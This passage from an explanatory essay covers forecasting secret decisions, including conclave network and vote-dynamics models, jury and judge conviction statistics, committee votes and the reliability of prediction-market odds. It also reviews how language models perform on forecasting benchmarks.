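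Prevost's absence from the starting list explains only part of the failure. When Antonioni and colleagues added him after the election and ran the model again, he still had no substantial chance overall, although he came a close second when only relations with other religions counted.

Soda and colleagues ignored the cardinals' opinions and looked at their connections. They linked cardinals who sat on the same Vatican bodies or had taken part in one another's consecration as bishops. They then measured each man's status, his position as a link between others, and his capacity to build a coalition. For status they used eigenvector centrality, in which a person's score is proportional to the sum of his contacts' scores:

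xᵢ = (1/λ) Σ xⱼ, summed over the contacts j of person i

Knowing a few well-connected people can therefore count for more than knowing many isolated ones. Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope* explains how to calculate each person's score. Everyone starts with a score of 1. Each round replaces every person's score with the sum of their contacts' scores, then divides all the scores by the largest. After enough rounds, the scores stabilize.

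Before the vote, Bocconi University in Milan published Orlando's article *In the Network of the Conclave*, which listed the top five cardinals on each measure. Prevost ranked first for status but outside the top five on the other two measures, which Anders Arborelius and Tagle led. Soda said in the article, "We do not claim to predict the outcome of the Conclave."

Later accounts rank Prevost higher than the list that Bocconi published before the vote. Soda and Rizzo (2025), in *Network analysis identified Prevost as a Conclave frontrunner*, rank him first, second and eighth on the three measures, and say that the team published its measures before the white smoke. But the published list did not place him in the top five for linking others, so he cannot have been second on that measure then. According to the research paper, the results released before the vote came from an earlier dataset,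 and the paper's main rankings use a broader one. Prevost also comes first on all three measures if the network leaves out the consecrations. Because his rank depends on which ties the researchers include, an assistant should judge the study by the list published before the vote.

On that list, three different men led the three measures. A method no better than chance would include the winner among three names 2.3% of the time (3 in 133), so the result would be fairly impressive if this had been the only attempt. But journalists, bookmakers and other modellers were also naming candidates, and people remember whoever was right. If 30 independent studies, each no better than chance, had named three men, there would be a 50% chance that at least one study included the winner. Scientific American acknowledges that the success could have been a fluke. Orlando's article also says that the same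 model would have placed Bergoglio at the margins of the network in 2013. A forecaster might reasonably give well-connected cardinals somewhat more weight at the next conclave, but one partial success doesn't justify much more.

Crokidakis simulated how long conclaves last. The ten candidates in the model are only numbers, so it cannot help predict who will be elected. The model reproduces the number of ballots in eight conclaves from 1939 to 2025 quite well, but Crokidakis adjusted the probability that a cardinal switches to the leading candidate separately for each conclave, from 5% for 1958 to 40% for 1939. Because each result had its own adjustable number, the good fit is weak evidence for the model. A forecaster would also need to know the right probability before the voting began.

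### When votes attract votes

Benjamini, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Conclave Process*, removed the cardinals' opinions altogether. In their mathematical model all candidates begin equal and the first ballot is random. In every later ballot, each cardinal votes for candidate i with probability

P(vote for i) = vᵢ^α / Σ vⱼ^α

where vᵢ is the number of votes that candidate i got in the previous ballot. The exponent α sets how strongly votes attract further votes.

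Suppose one candidate has 30 votes and another has 25, so the leader has 1.2 times as many. If α is 1, the expected ratio in the next ballot is still 1.2. If α is 2, it rises to 30²/25², or 1.44. If the votes follow these expectations, the ratio then grows to 2.07 one ballot later and 4.30 the ballot after that.

Benjamini and colleagues proved that the relationship between the number of voters and the number of ballots changes sharply at α = 1. Below 1, the number of ballots grows at least exponentially with the number of voters. At 1 it grows in proportion, and above 1 it grows so slowly that ten billion voters would finish within a few ballots. They also proved that if α is above 2, the winner is almost surely the leader, or one of the joint leaders, after the first ballot. If α is between about 1.41 and 2, the winner is almost surely the leader after the second. These results hold for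 very large electorates, and with 133 voters an early leader is more likely to lose.

In this model, every cardinal has exactly a 1/133 chance before the first ballot, because nothing distinguishes them. Even a forecaster who knew the model perfectly could do no better than assign them equal probabilities. After two ballots, someone in the chapel might be almost certain who would win, while people in St Peter's Square would have seen only black smoke. A quick, lopsided election can therefore result from small accidents, and it is not evidence that a better forecaster would have predicted the winner.

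Real cardinals do seem to respond to the vote counts. The econometrician J. T. Toman studied seven conclaves from 1914 to 1978, using votes that leaked afterwards. According to Vaughan Williams and Paton's summary, candidates who did well in one ballot tended to do well in the next, and those gaining votes tended to gain more. Religion News Service's *Picking the pope* reports Toman's finding that the vote counts did more than private conversations to unite the cardinals. The 2005 conclave looked similar, with Ratzinger reportedly rising from just under 50 votes to 65 and finally to 84.

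But some things work against the leader. Toman found that overnight conversations tended to cost the leader votes. Between 20 and 60% of the cardinals stuck with one candidate throughout, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How do cardinals divine the will of God?* (2013). The first-ballot leader also seems to have lost the last two conclaves. In 2013 Scola reportedly had about 35 votes to Bergoglio's 20. In 2025 Péter Erdő led, with Prevost and Parolin on 20 to 30 votes each, according to the National Catholic Reporter's description of a book by the journalists Elisabetta Piqué and Gerard O'Connell. These counts rest on unofficial accounts of a secret ballot, but if they are roughly right, the version of the model with α above 2 doesn't fit.

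The model leaves out what the cardinals expected. Some had thought Parolin would start with 40 to 45 votes, so 20 to 30 looked like failure, while a similar number for Prevost was a pleasant surprise. The book also suggests that chance played a part. Erdő was drawn by lot to read out the first ballot, and his voice weakened as he went on. Prevost was drawn the next morning and read firmly. Stories like these are easy to tell once everyone knows who won, but if they are even partly true, a random draw inside the chapel helped decide the election, and no outside forecaster could have known about it.

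*Electing the pope* (Ponsatí and Zápal, 2026) starts from the voters' preferences instead. In its model, a candidate is electable if enough voters prefer him to endless disagreement, and stable if too few prefer somebody else. If this model is closer to the truth, early accidents matter less, and an outsider who knew the cardinals' preferences could forecast quite well. But the public doesn't know those preferences, so the assistant should still spread its forecast widely before the first ballot.

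### Prizes with useful earlier results

For some prizes, the public sees an earlier result. The Academy Awards have public nominees, and Hollywood's professional guilds give their own prizes shortly beforehand, often to the same films. Some guild members also vote for the Academy Awards, so a guild prize is a partial preview of the Academy vote.

As an invented example, suppose five nominees have equal chances and a guild picks the eventual winner 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four. When the guild announces its pick, that nominee's probability rises from 20% to 80%, the others fall to 5% each, and the entropy drops from 2.32 bits to 1.12. The 20-name list of cardinals reduced entropy by less, about 0.7 bits, from a much larger total. A second and third guild prize would add less information than the first, because the guilds' members have similar tastes and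 see the same publicity.

An earlier round of the same prize can help too. The Booker Prize judges usually publish a longlist of 12 or 13 books and later a shortlist of six. Going from 13 equally likely candidates to six removes 1.1 bits of uncertainty, and the evidence is reliable because it comes from the people who will choose the winner. A conclave also has earlier rounds, but the cardinals keep the counts secret.

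The Nobel Prizes have no defined shortlist, as The Conversation notes, but some earlier awards help predict the science prizes. Many winners of the Lasker Awards for medical research have later won a Nobel, sometimes many years later. If 40 living Lasker winners without a Nobel together had a 40% chance of supplying this year's laureate, their average chance would be only 1%. An assistant can say that a particular Lasker winner has a good chance of winning a Nobel eventually, but it should give a much lower probability for this October.

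## Estimating when the evidence is public and only the vote is secret: juries and committees

A criminal trial is public until the jury begins to deliberate. Anyone in the courtroom can hear the same witnesses as the jurors, read the charges and look up the standard of proof, which is guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An assistant with good reports of a trial therefore has much of the evidence the jurors will discuss, though it knows almost nothing about the jurors themselves. For the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve, it also has years of each member's past votes. It can often move further from the base rate for trials and these two institutions than for a conclave.

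### Which trials to count

US federal courts closed the cases of 82,042 criminal defendants in the year to September 2025 and convicted 93% of them, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense*. That rate is of little use for forecasting a jury's verdict, because nearly all the convicted defendants had pleaded guilty. Juries reached verdicts on only 1,324 defendants.

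The table compares several base rates. The county figures come from the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*, and the English figures come from research by Cheryl Thomas described in the *New Law Journal*.

| Comparison set | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| All federal defendants, 2025 | 93% |
| Federal jury verdicts, 2025 | 90% (1,189 of 1,324) |
| – fraud | 93% (201 of 215) |
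| – firearms | 85% (210 of 246) |
| – assault | 72% (38 of 53) |
| Federal verdicts by a judge alone, 2025 | 75% (174 of 231) |
| Felony jury trials in 30 large US counties, 1990s | 71% |
| Jury verdicts on rape charges, England and Wales, 2007–2021 | 58% |

The county rate is lower partly because it includes trials without a verdict. Juries convicted in 79% of the county trials that reached a verdict. The federal table has no column for hung juries, so its 90% applies only if the jury reaches a verdict.

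Rates can also change over time. Thomas found that the English jury conviction rate for rape charges rose from 55% in 2007 to 75% in 2021, according to the Law Gazette. For the narrower charge of raping a woman or girl aged 16 or over, the latest annual rate was 67% and the 15-year average was 58%, so an assistant forecasting such a trial in 2022 would have done better to start from 67%. The federal rate has been steadier, staying between 84% and 90% in 2015 and in each year from 2020 to 2024, based on the counts in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Method of Disposition*.

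A narrow comparison set resembles the case more closely but contains fewer trials. One compromise is to blend it with a wider set:

Blended rate = (convictions + m × wider rate) / (trials + m)

Here m is the weight given to the wider rate, measured in trials. With m at 20, a value chosen by judgement, the federal assault rate becomes (38 + 18) / (53 + 20), or 77%.

The same formula helps with a surprising local record. Polantz reported for CNN in *‘They’ve lost the jury pool’* that federal prosecutors in Washington, DC had won only four of their first eight trials of 2026. If they had a 90% chance of winning each trial, the probability of a record that bad would be 0.5%. But reporters look for unusual records, and if 90 courts each held eight trials at that same 90% chance, the probability of at least one such record would be 36%. The formula gives prosecutors a 79% chance of winning the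 next Washington trial. An assistant might go lower, because people who had dealt with the city's juries told Polantz that jurors had lost trust in the Justice Department.

### What the judge would have decided

The classic study of juries is *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They asked judges in 3,576 trials from the 1950s how they would have decided the case, and the judges agreed with the jury 78% of the time. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with about 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. These judges recorded their verdicts before hearing the jury's, and agreed with the jury 75% of the time. Both figures divide hung juries equally between conviction and acquittal.

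By comparison, someone who always guessed "guilty" would have been right 67% of the time in the older study and 68% in the newer one. Knowing the opinion of the judge, who had sat through the whole trial, therefore added only 11 and 7 points, respectively. The judges weren't trying to predict the jury, though, and might have done better if they had been.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the newer study, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, and the reverse happened in 6%. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) also describes the jury as overwhelmingly the more lenient side in disagreements. When the judge would have convicted, the jury convicted 72% of the time, acquitted 20% of the time and hung in the rest. So even if an assistant finds the prosecution's case convincing, it should leave a fair amount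 of probability for an acquittal or a hung jury.

How much room a forecast should leave for a jury to disagree with the judge may depend on the place. Judges and juries agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into these differences, since lawyers in each city decide which cases to settle and which to take to trial, partly based on what they expect from local juries. Similar selection may explain why federal judges sitting alone convict less often than federal juries do.

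### First votes in the jury room

*The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003) used jurors' questionnaires from the same four courts to compare first ballots with verdicts. Of the 89 juries in which a strong majority first voted to convict, 11 acquitted. Of the 71 in which a strong majority first voted to acquit, three convicted. Another two of the 160 juries hung, so the verdict matched the early majority 90% of the time.

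Smaller majorities predict the verdict less reliably, and deliberation then seems to favour the defendant. In a review of experiments with mock juries, a two-thirds majority for conviction led to a guilty verdict 67% of the time, while one for acquittal led to a not-guilty verdict 94% of the time. But mock jurors know that their verdict won't free or imprison anyone. Real juries that began evenly split convicted in five of ten cases in Kalven and Zeisel's data and in 71% of 24 cases in a later study.

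An outside forecaster can't see the first ballot, but can still predict a good share of verdicts by understanding the evidence, if jurors' early votes depend on that evidence and the early majority usually wins. Waters and Hans found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot when the evidence was stronger. Discussion matters too. About four in ten jurors told Hans and colleagues that their jury first voted in the middle or later stages of deliberation, when some people had probably already changed their minds.

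### Long deliberations and notes to the judge

The law professor Rick Sarre told Crikey that many barristers feel an acquittal becomes more likely the longer a jury stays out. But he called the outcome "simply unpredictable", since one juror wavering in either direction might be causing the delay.

Brunell, Dave and Morgan (2007), in *Time to Deliberate*, tested the idea on 473 criminal trials in Portland, Oregon, from the 1970s. They estimated a hazard ratio of 1.22 for guilty verdicts. This means that, among juries still deliberating at any given moment, those heading for a conviction were finishing at 1.22 times the rate of those heading for an acquittal, with the number of charges and some other features held equal. If that ratio stays constant, it gives a rough likelihood ratio for a long wait:

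Share of convicting juries still out = (share of acquitting juries still out)^1.22

Suppose the jury has been out so long that only 20% of acquitting juries would still be deliberating. About 14% of convicting juries would still be out, so the likelihood ratio is 0.14/0.20, or 0.7. A forecast of 80% for conviction then falls to 74%. The barristers may be right that a long deliberation makes conviction less likely, but the effect is small.

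There are good reasons not to adjust the number further. Brunell and colleagues dropped deliberations of more than 500 minutes as outliers, so their estimate doesn't cover the multi-day waits that get the most news coverage. Juries also took longer when there were more charges, so a day may be long for a single theft but short for a complex fraud. The summary of the published version, *Factors Affecting the Length of Time a Jury Deliberates* (Brunell, Dave and Morgan, 2009), lists case complexity, unanimity and jury selection as influences on deliberation time, but not the verdict.

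A long wait is better evidence about whether the jury will agree at all than about which verdict it will reach. In the four courts that Hans and colleagues studied, hung juries deliberated for about twice as long on average as juries that reached a verdict. As the hours pass, an assistant should therefore move some probability to a hung jury, and a little from conviction to acquittal.

Jurors' questions to the judge are harder to use, and there seems to be little systematic research on them. A request to hear a witness's testimony again could come from a juror who has doubts or from one who wants to settle another juror's doubts. The assistant should leave its forecast roughly unchanged unless it can explain why a jury heading toward one verdict would be much more likely to ask the question.

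Some jury notes are explicit. In *Peter Anthony Traylor v. The State of Texas* (Newell, 2018), a burglary case, the jury wrote that it unanimously found the defendant not guilty of the main charge but could not agree on a lesser one. The judge told the jurors to continue, but they remained deadlocked, and the judge declared a mistrial. A second trial ended in a conviction. The note was excellent evidence of the jurors' views that day, but treating it as a final acquittal would have been wrong.

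### Hung juries and split verdicts

In the 30 counties, 6% of felony jury trials ended with a hung jury and another 4% in a mistrial for some other reason. The rate of hung juries ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials, it was 2 to 3% between 1980 and 1997. Hans and colleagues found that juries hung more often when jurors considered the evidence close, and never in the group of trials with the clearest evidence.

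The assistant also has to decide what counts as a hung jury. In the four-court study, juries failed to agree on every charge in 7.5% of trials, on the first charge in 9.6%, and on at least one charge in 12.8%. The question "Will the jury convict?" has no clear answer when the outcome differs by charge, as in the trial of Marion Barry, a former mayor of Washington, where the jury convicted on one charge, acquitted on another and hung on the rest.

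Suppose a defendant faces three charges, and the assistant gives each an 80% chance of conviction. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of conviction on all three would be 51%, and the chance of conviction on at least one would be 99%. If every verdict depended only on whether the jury believed the same witness, both chances would be 80%. Most real trials are probably between these two cases. The assistant should check whether the charges share the same disputed evidence before it multiplies the probabilities, and it should say whether its forecast is for conviction on a particular charge, on all of them, or on at least one.

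### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose a user asks about a felony trial in a large American city, and the assistant has no local figures. In the 30 counties, juries convicted 71 times for every 19 acquittals. If the jury reaches a verdict, the odds of conviction are therefore 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%.

The trial reports then suggest that the prosecution's evidence is strong. Eisenberg and colleagues had judges rate the evidence from 1 to 7, and their data give a likelihood ratio for a rating of 6 or 7. Judges gave one in 98 of the 201 trials that ended in conviction and in 15 of the 87 that ended in acquittal:

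Likelihood ratio = (98/201) / (15/87) = 0.488 / 0.172 = 2.8

The odds rise to about 10.6 to 1, or 91%.

But the ratio depends on only 15 acquittals. Its 95% range runs from about 1.7 to 4.6, so sampling error alone could put the probability between 87% and 94%. The bigger problem is that the judges heard every witness, while the assistant has read news reports. Its view that the evidence is strong might be as informative as a judge's, or it might be uninformative, in which case the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 79%. The plausible range is therefore 79% to 94%.

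If the assistant thinks both possibilities are equally likely, it can average 91% and 79% to get 85%. Doubt about the evidence has widened the range and pulled the forecast back towards the base rate.

The last step is to allow for a trial without a verdict. The county rate was 10%, but strong evidence makes a hung jury less likely, so 8% seems reasonable. The other 92% divides into 78% for conviction and 14% for acquittal.

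The starting point mattered as much as the evidence. With the federal base rate of 90%, the same ratio of 2.8 would have produced 96% instead of 91%. The assistant can't apply the ratio again for each convincing witness, because the judges rated the whole case.

### Committees that signal and committees that don't

Besides giving speeches, members of the Federal Open Market Committee publish their own interest rate projections four times a year. They generally try to avoid surprising investors, so a clear change of tone shortly before the quiet period is strong evidence about the coming decision.

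Some decisions are still hard to forecast. In September 2024 investors were divided over whether the Federal Reserve would cut rates by a quarter or half a point, and it cut them by half a point. The decision can also be easier to forecast than how the members will split. In August 2025 the Bank of England made a cut that investors widely expected, but its nine-member committee needed a second round of voting to reach a 5–4 majority.

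When members' views are partly known, an assistant can count votes. Suppose four members of a nine-person committee clearly favour a cut, three oppose it, and two are undecided, each with a 50% chance of supporting it. The cut needs one more vote. If the two decide independently, it has a 75% chance of passing. If they always vote together, the chance is 50%. Past votes can help because they show which members tend to vote together.

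Outsiders had much less evidence to work with under the International Olympic Committee's old method of choosing host cities. About a hundred members voted by secret ballot, and the city with the fewest votes dropped out after each round. Paris was the favourite for the 2012 Games. London led the first round by one vote, and Madrid led the second but went out in the third. London then beat Paris 54–50 in the final round, a result that three members could have reversed by switching their votes. Four years later Chicago, another favourite, went out in the first round of voting for the 2016 Games.

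Members can promise their votes to several cities, and nobody can check afterwards. A reporter's count of promised votes is therefore weak evidence, even if members did make every promise it includes. The order of elimination adds uncertainty, since a city can be many members' second choice and still be eliminated early.

The International Olympic Committee has since changed its rules and now usually picks a preferred host before the members vote. In 2021 the members approved Brisbane for 2032 by 72 votes to 5, a result that was easy to forecast even though the ballot was secret. Contested elections for the committee's own posts remain harder to forecast. In March 2025 Kirsty Coventry won the presidency in the first round with 49 of 97 votes, although many reports had expected a close race over several rounds.

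### The US Supreme Court

The Supreme Court publishes the legal arguments and the lower court's decision, and each justice has a long voting record. The justices also question the lawyers in public and tend to ask more questions of the side they will vote against, so their questions are better evidence than a jury's notes.

A forecast of US Supreme Court decisions should be more accurate than always guessing that the court will reverse the decision below, which is right in roughly two thirds of the cases it hears. During the term that began in October 2002, Andrew Martin, Kevin Quinn, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim compared a statistical model with a panel of legal experts. The model used only six facts about each case, such as its subject and which court it came from. It predicted 75% of the results correctly, while the experts predicted 59%, which is worse than always guessing reversal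 would do in a typical term. Because there were only 68 cases, the model's lead over always guessing reversal was much less certain than its lead over the experts.

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman later tested a larger model on nearly two centuries of decisions. It got about 70% of the results right, and over the past century it beat a simple rule based on the more common result by nearly five percentage points. The gain is useful, but this accuracy would support a forecast of 70 or 75% in an ordinary case rather than 95%.

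Higher figures often come from an easier task. *DRAssist* (2025) cites a model that correctly predicts 83% of individual justices' votes, but it predicts each vote from the other eight in the same case, which outsiders don't know until the court announces its decision. *DRAssist* also cites a model of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 75%, but that model used the court's judgments, which judges write after they have decided.

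Results for language models are harder to interpret. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on cases that had divided the judges. Agreement with the court was 54% for GPT-4o, 53% for Claude 3.5 and 46% for Gemini 1.5, so none did much better than a coin toss. These models are now old, and the test used hard cases and short summaries. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) is more up to date, with 40 models and 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, but it asked the models how they would vote as justices rather than how the justices would vote. A decided case's result may also be in a model's training data, so only undecided cases give a clean test of forecasting.

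The three older models agreed with one another more often than with the courts, perhaps because they were trained on similar legal texts. When several models pick the same winner, their agreement should count for less than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

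## How much weight betting odds deserve

A user who asks who the next pope will be has often already seen the betting odds, and an assistant with web search can easily find them. Odds on a secret vote look like odds on a football match, with a percentage beside each name. How far the assistant should move its forecast towards those odds depends on whether the bettors could have known anything about how the vote would go.

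### The 2025 conclave market

Traders bet about $40 million on the 2025 conclave. Around $30 million went through Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. Much of the rest went through Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market.

Just before Pope Francis died, Polymarket traders priced "no new pope in 2025" at 66%, according to Axios' *Papal betting markets put their money on the next Pope* (2025). After his death, Pietro Parolin rose to 37% and Luis Antonio Tagle to 26%, with only $3 million bet in the market. By the start of the conclave, the total was about ten times as large, and Parolin had fallen to about 28% and Tagle to about 20%. Robert Prevost, who was elected, stood at 1 to 2%. Traders had bet more than $28 million on other candidates, according to CoinDesk (2025).

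White smoke appeared on the second day of the conclave, and Parolin jumped to 68% on Kalshi. A little over an hour later, a cardinal read out Prevost's name. A screenshot reproduced by Futurism (2025) showed Prevost at 0.3% on Polymarket around that time. One Polymarket user made a profit of $63,683 on a little over $1,000, according to CNN. Trading on Kalshi continued for 12 minutes after the announcement, Edelstein (2025) reported, so an assistant that looks up an old price should check its time to avoid treating a price from those minutes as a forecast.

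Silver thinks Parolin's price rose because traders saw a quick decision as good news for the front-runners. That is reasonable up to a point, since a man who starts with many votes needs fewer ballots to reach two thirds.

But the smoke did not show who had started with many votes. Suppose that a quick finish always means the early leader has won, and that every possible leader is equally likely to win quickly. Parolin's chance after the smoke is then the chance that he was the early leader. To pay 68 cents, traders had to be about 68% sure that he was leading inside a sealed chapel. (The earlier price is consistent with this if a leader wins 41% of the time, since 0.68 × 0.41 gives 28%.) Someone who was only 30% sure that Parolin was leading should have left his chance of winning at about 30%.

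That assumption seems to have been false. According to unofficial accounts, Péter Erdő led the first ballot, and Parolin had about as many votes as Prevost.

### Two scores for the same odds

The table compares the odds with an equal split among the 133 electors. Lower is better in both score columns.

| Forecast | Chance given to Prevost | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.75% | 7.06 | 0.99 |
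| Odds before the conclave | 1% | 6.64 | at least 1.10 |
| Odds after the smoke | 1% (assumed) | 6.64 | at least 1.44 |

In natural logarithms, the log scores are 4.89 for equal shares and 4.61 for the odds. The Brier scores for the odds are minimums because they count only Parolin, Tagle and Prevost before the conclave, and only Parolin and Prevost after the smoke. Including the other candidates with prices above zero would raise the scores slightly.

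So the odds before the conclave beat equal shares on one rule and lost on the other. Multiplying out the Brier score shows why:

Brier score = 1 − 2 × (winner's probability) + Σ pᵢ²

The last term, which has no equivalent in the log score, grows when a forecaster concentrates probability on a few names. It is 0.008 for equal shares and at least 0.118 for the odds, nearly all of it from Parolin and Tagle. If those two candidates' odds had stayed the same, traders would have needed to give Prevost about 6.5% to match the score for equal shares.

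The win on the log score doesn't mean much either. A contract on Kalshi can't trade below one cent, which is more than an equal share of 0.75%, so even a candidate every trader had ruled out would have been priced above that. Prices that add up to more than a dollar also inflate every candidate's probability. If they added up to $1.33, dividing by the total would lower Prevost from 1% to 0.75%. If he was at 0.3% after the smoke, the log score at that moment was 8.38, clearly worse than for equal shares.

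### Why one miss proves little

In August 2026 both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied to critics that "5% is not 0%". The reply is self-serving but correct. Grigera Naón lists two other 2026 races in which a candidate at about 75% lost. If the three races were independent and the odds were right, the chance of all three favorites losing would be about 0.3%. But a reporter picks out the upsets from a long list of races.

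The same defence applies to the conclave. Before it began, the betting odds implied about a 52% chance that someone other than the two favourites, Parolin and Tagle, would win, although each of the other candidates was individually unlikely to.

Suppose someone suspects that Parolin's real chance was 14%, half of what the odds implied. He would lose 86% of the time if that was right and 72% of the time if the odds were, so his defeat favours the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. If favourites at 28% win 14% of the time, it would take about 54 conclaves, on average, to build up evidence of 20 to 1 for the lower figure, or more than five centuries at the pace since 1978.

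An assistant has to ask instead what the traders could have known, and look at how odds have done on other questions.

### When prices carry knowledge

Silver, who consults for Polymarket, offers a checklist for judging how reliable a prediction market is. The table applies it to election night, when officials are already counting votes, and to a conclave. Most of the answers are Silver's.

| Question | Election night | Conclave |
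|---|---|---|
| Is there a lot of money in the market? | Yes, including in stock futures | Tens of millions of dollars, but probably little from institutions |
| Does the typical trader know the subject? | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| Can professionals with capital correct mistakes? | Yes: banks, hedge funds and skilled hobbyists | Unlikely |
| Can a statistical model help? | Yes, though building one is hard | Hardly |
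| Does the event repeat often enough to learn from? | Major elections come a couple of times a year | Once every decade or two |
| Can local or inside knowledge reach traders? | Yes, from particular states and counties | The electors are cut off |

Trading volume is the figure most likely to mislead an assistant, because it is the easiest to look up. Thirty million dollars in bets mostly makes a price more expensive to move and doesn't show that the bettors did much research. If none of them know what is happening in the chapel, more betting just averages more guesses. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that in Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts took place at less accurate prices than single-contract trades. The pattern was not robust on Polymarket, but it is a reason not to assume that large bets are informed.

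Some of the people who know most about the Church may also avoid betting. The Church once threatened to excommunicate people who bet on conclaves, and many jurisdictions still ban the practice, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Silver notes that some Catholics consider such bets immoral.

Local knowledge is harder to rule out. A reader in Italy commented under Silver's article that Prevost had been among the four or five most likely names there in the last week, and that some newspapers made him the favourite after the first day. People remember such things more easily once they know the winner. But an assistant can check the claim by searching the Italian press from before the election. If it holds up, traders in other countries missed published opinions they could have read.

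Other sealed deliberations differ on the items in this list. Odds on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions deserve a lot of weight because the Fed decides eight times a year, professionals with a great deal of capital trade on the result, and its officials talk in public. A local criminal trial may attract hardly any betting. The Peace Prize market resembles a conclave market, except that a few people know the answer for some weeks before the announcement, which matters mainly when the price suddenly moves.

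### How coverage and odds feed each other

Silver's main worry is a feedback loop between the press and the market. Traders read that Parolin was the front-runner, newspapers reported the odds, and everyone assumed that somebody else knew something. Parolin's odds could rise from 25% to 30% this way without anyone learning how any cardinal meant to vote.

Part of this loop is now routine. News organisations have made deals with Kalshi and Polymarket, and some show betting odds on the same screens as polls, according to Santa Clara University. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades with news articles from 2024 and 2025. They looked for moves in a market's odds of at least five percentage points that came with a burst of one-sided buying or selling. In the days after such a move, news articles quoted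 that market's odds about 33% more often than in its ordinary weeks.

This doesn't prove that the moves caused the coverage, since the same event could have prompted both. A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size of the move did. Ibrahim and Zaki also could not measure how much coverage affects prices in turn, so any estimate of that effect is a guess.

A five-point move usually goes with an estimated $22,000 of trading, the median in markets where this could be measured. In the most prominent fifth, the median was about $57,000. One rich person with a hunch can therefore shift a number that newspapers quote as the market's view, although only about 1.4% of five-point moves led to a press citation within a week.

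### Calibration depends on the subject

Le measured calibration across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits a line to the log odds:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

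On Kalshi, political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every distance from the event. Between two days and a month before a market closed, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%, with a set to zero. Polymarket's political prices also tended to be too close to 50%. Within two days of the event, sports prices were close to calibrated, with b between 0.90 and 1.10, and weather prices were too extreme. For entertainment, which includes awards, b ranged from 0.81 to 1.11.

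Correcting the price by market category works badly for a conclave. Parolin's 28% becomes 15% if the conclave counts as politics and 27% if it counts as entertainment. The political correction would also shrink Prevost's 1% to 0.02%, but Le left out prices below 5 cents, so the correction was not meant for long shots. After the smoke appeared, the political figure for the last hour (1.34) would have raised Parolin from 68% to 73%.

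These corrections come from many contracts on events such as elections, where polls exist and traders learn from their mistakes. They adjust for how those traders misuse the information they have, so they can't make up for information that traders betting on a conclave never had.

### The case for the odds

Even so, betting odds are probably the best public summary of what outsiders think. A newspaper's list of twenty likely popes usually doesn't show how much likelier the first is than the twentieth. A market rates every candidate on one numerical scale, traders lose money when they are careless, and the numbers change within minutes of any news. Silver thinks Prevost's low price fairly reflected conventional wisdom, and that it is useful to have that wisdom in numbers.

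Traders never gave any candidate much more than a one-in-three chance before the conclave began. A reader who saw the odds for every candidate would have been less certain of the outcome than one who read only that Parolin was the front-runner.

The practical argument for using odds is that market prices are very hard to beat. It comes mostly from tests of language models, and it explains why a model may rely on odds too much.

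### What models do when they see the price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the version that allows any method, forecasters see the market's probability as it stood about ten days before their answers are due.

Some models, when given a market price, repeat it almost unchanged as their forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found a correlation of 0.994 between the predictions of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and the prices it was given. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. It also had the best score of any model on market questions at the time.

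Copying works because most attempts to improve on the price make it worse. In the original *ForecastBench* (2024), GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.069 on market questions when it could see the price. The market's own number scored 0.048. (Both are on the 0-to-1 scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.25.)

The pattern still held in August 2026, when Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none did demonstrably better. That test is slightly unfair because it uses the market price on the forecasts' due date, which nobody had seen. Against the older price that forecasters did see, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard still did no better than copying it would have.

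Adding the price raised the score of the benchmark's own simple models from 51.5 to 68.1, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Better systems can add information to the market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that keeps a running summary of its evidence as it searches. It scored 2.3 points above the market price on the same scale, but with only 200 market questions the gain was not statistically significant. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found a clearer gain on 76 ForecastBench market questions, using a score where lower is better. With the price but no search, their system scored 0.103, worse than the price alone at 0.096. It scored 0.085 with search but no price and 0.075 with both, so the search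 had found information that the price lacked.

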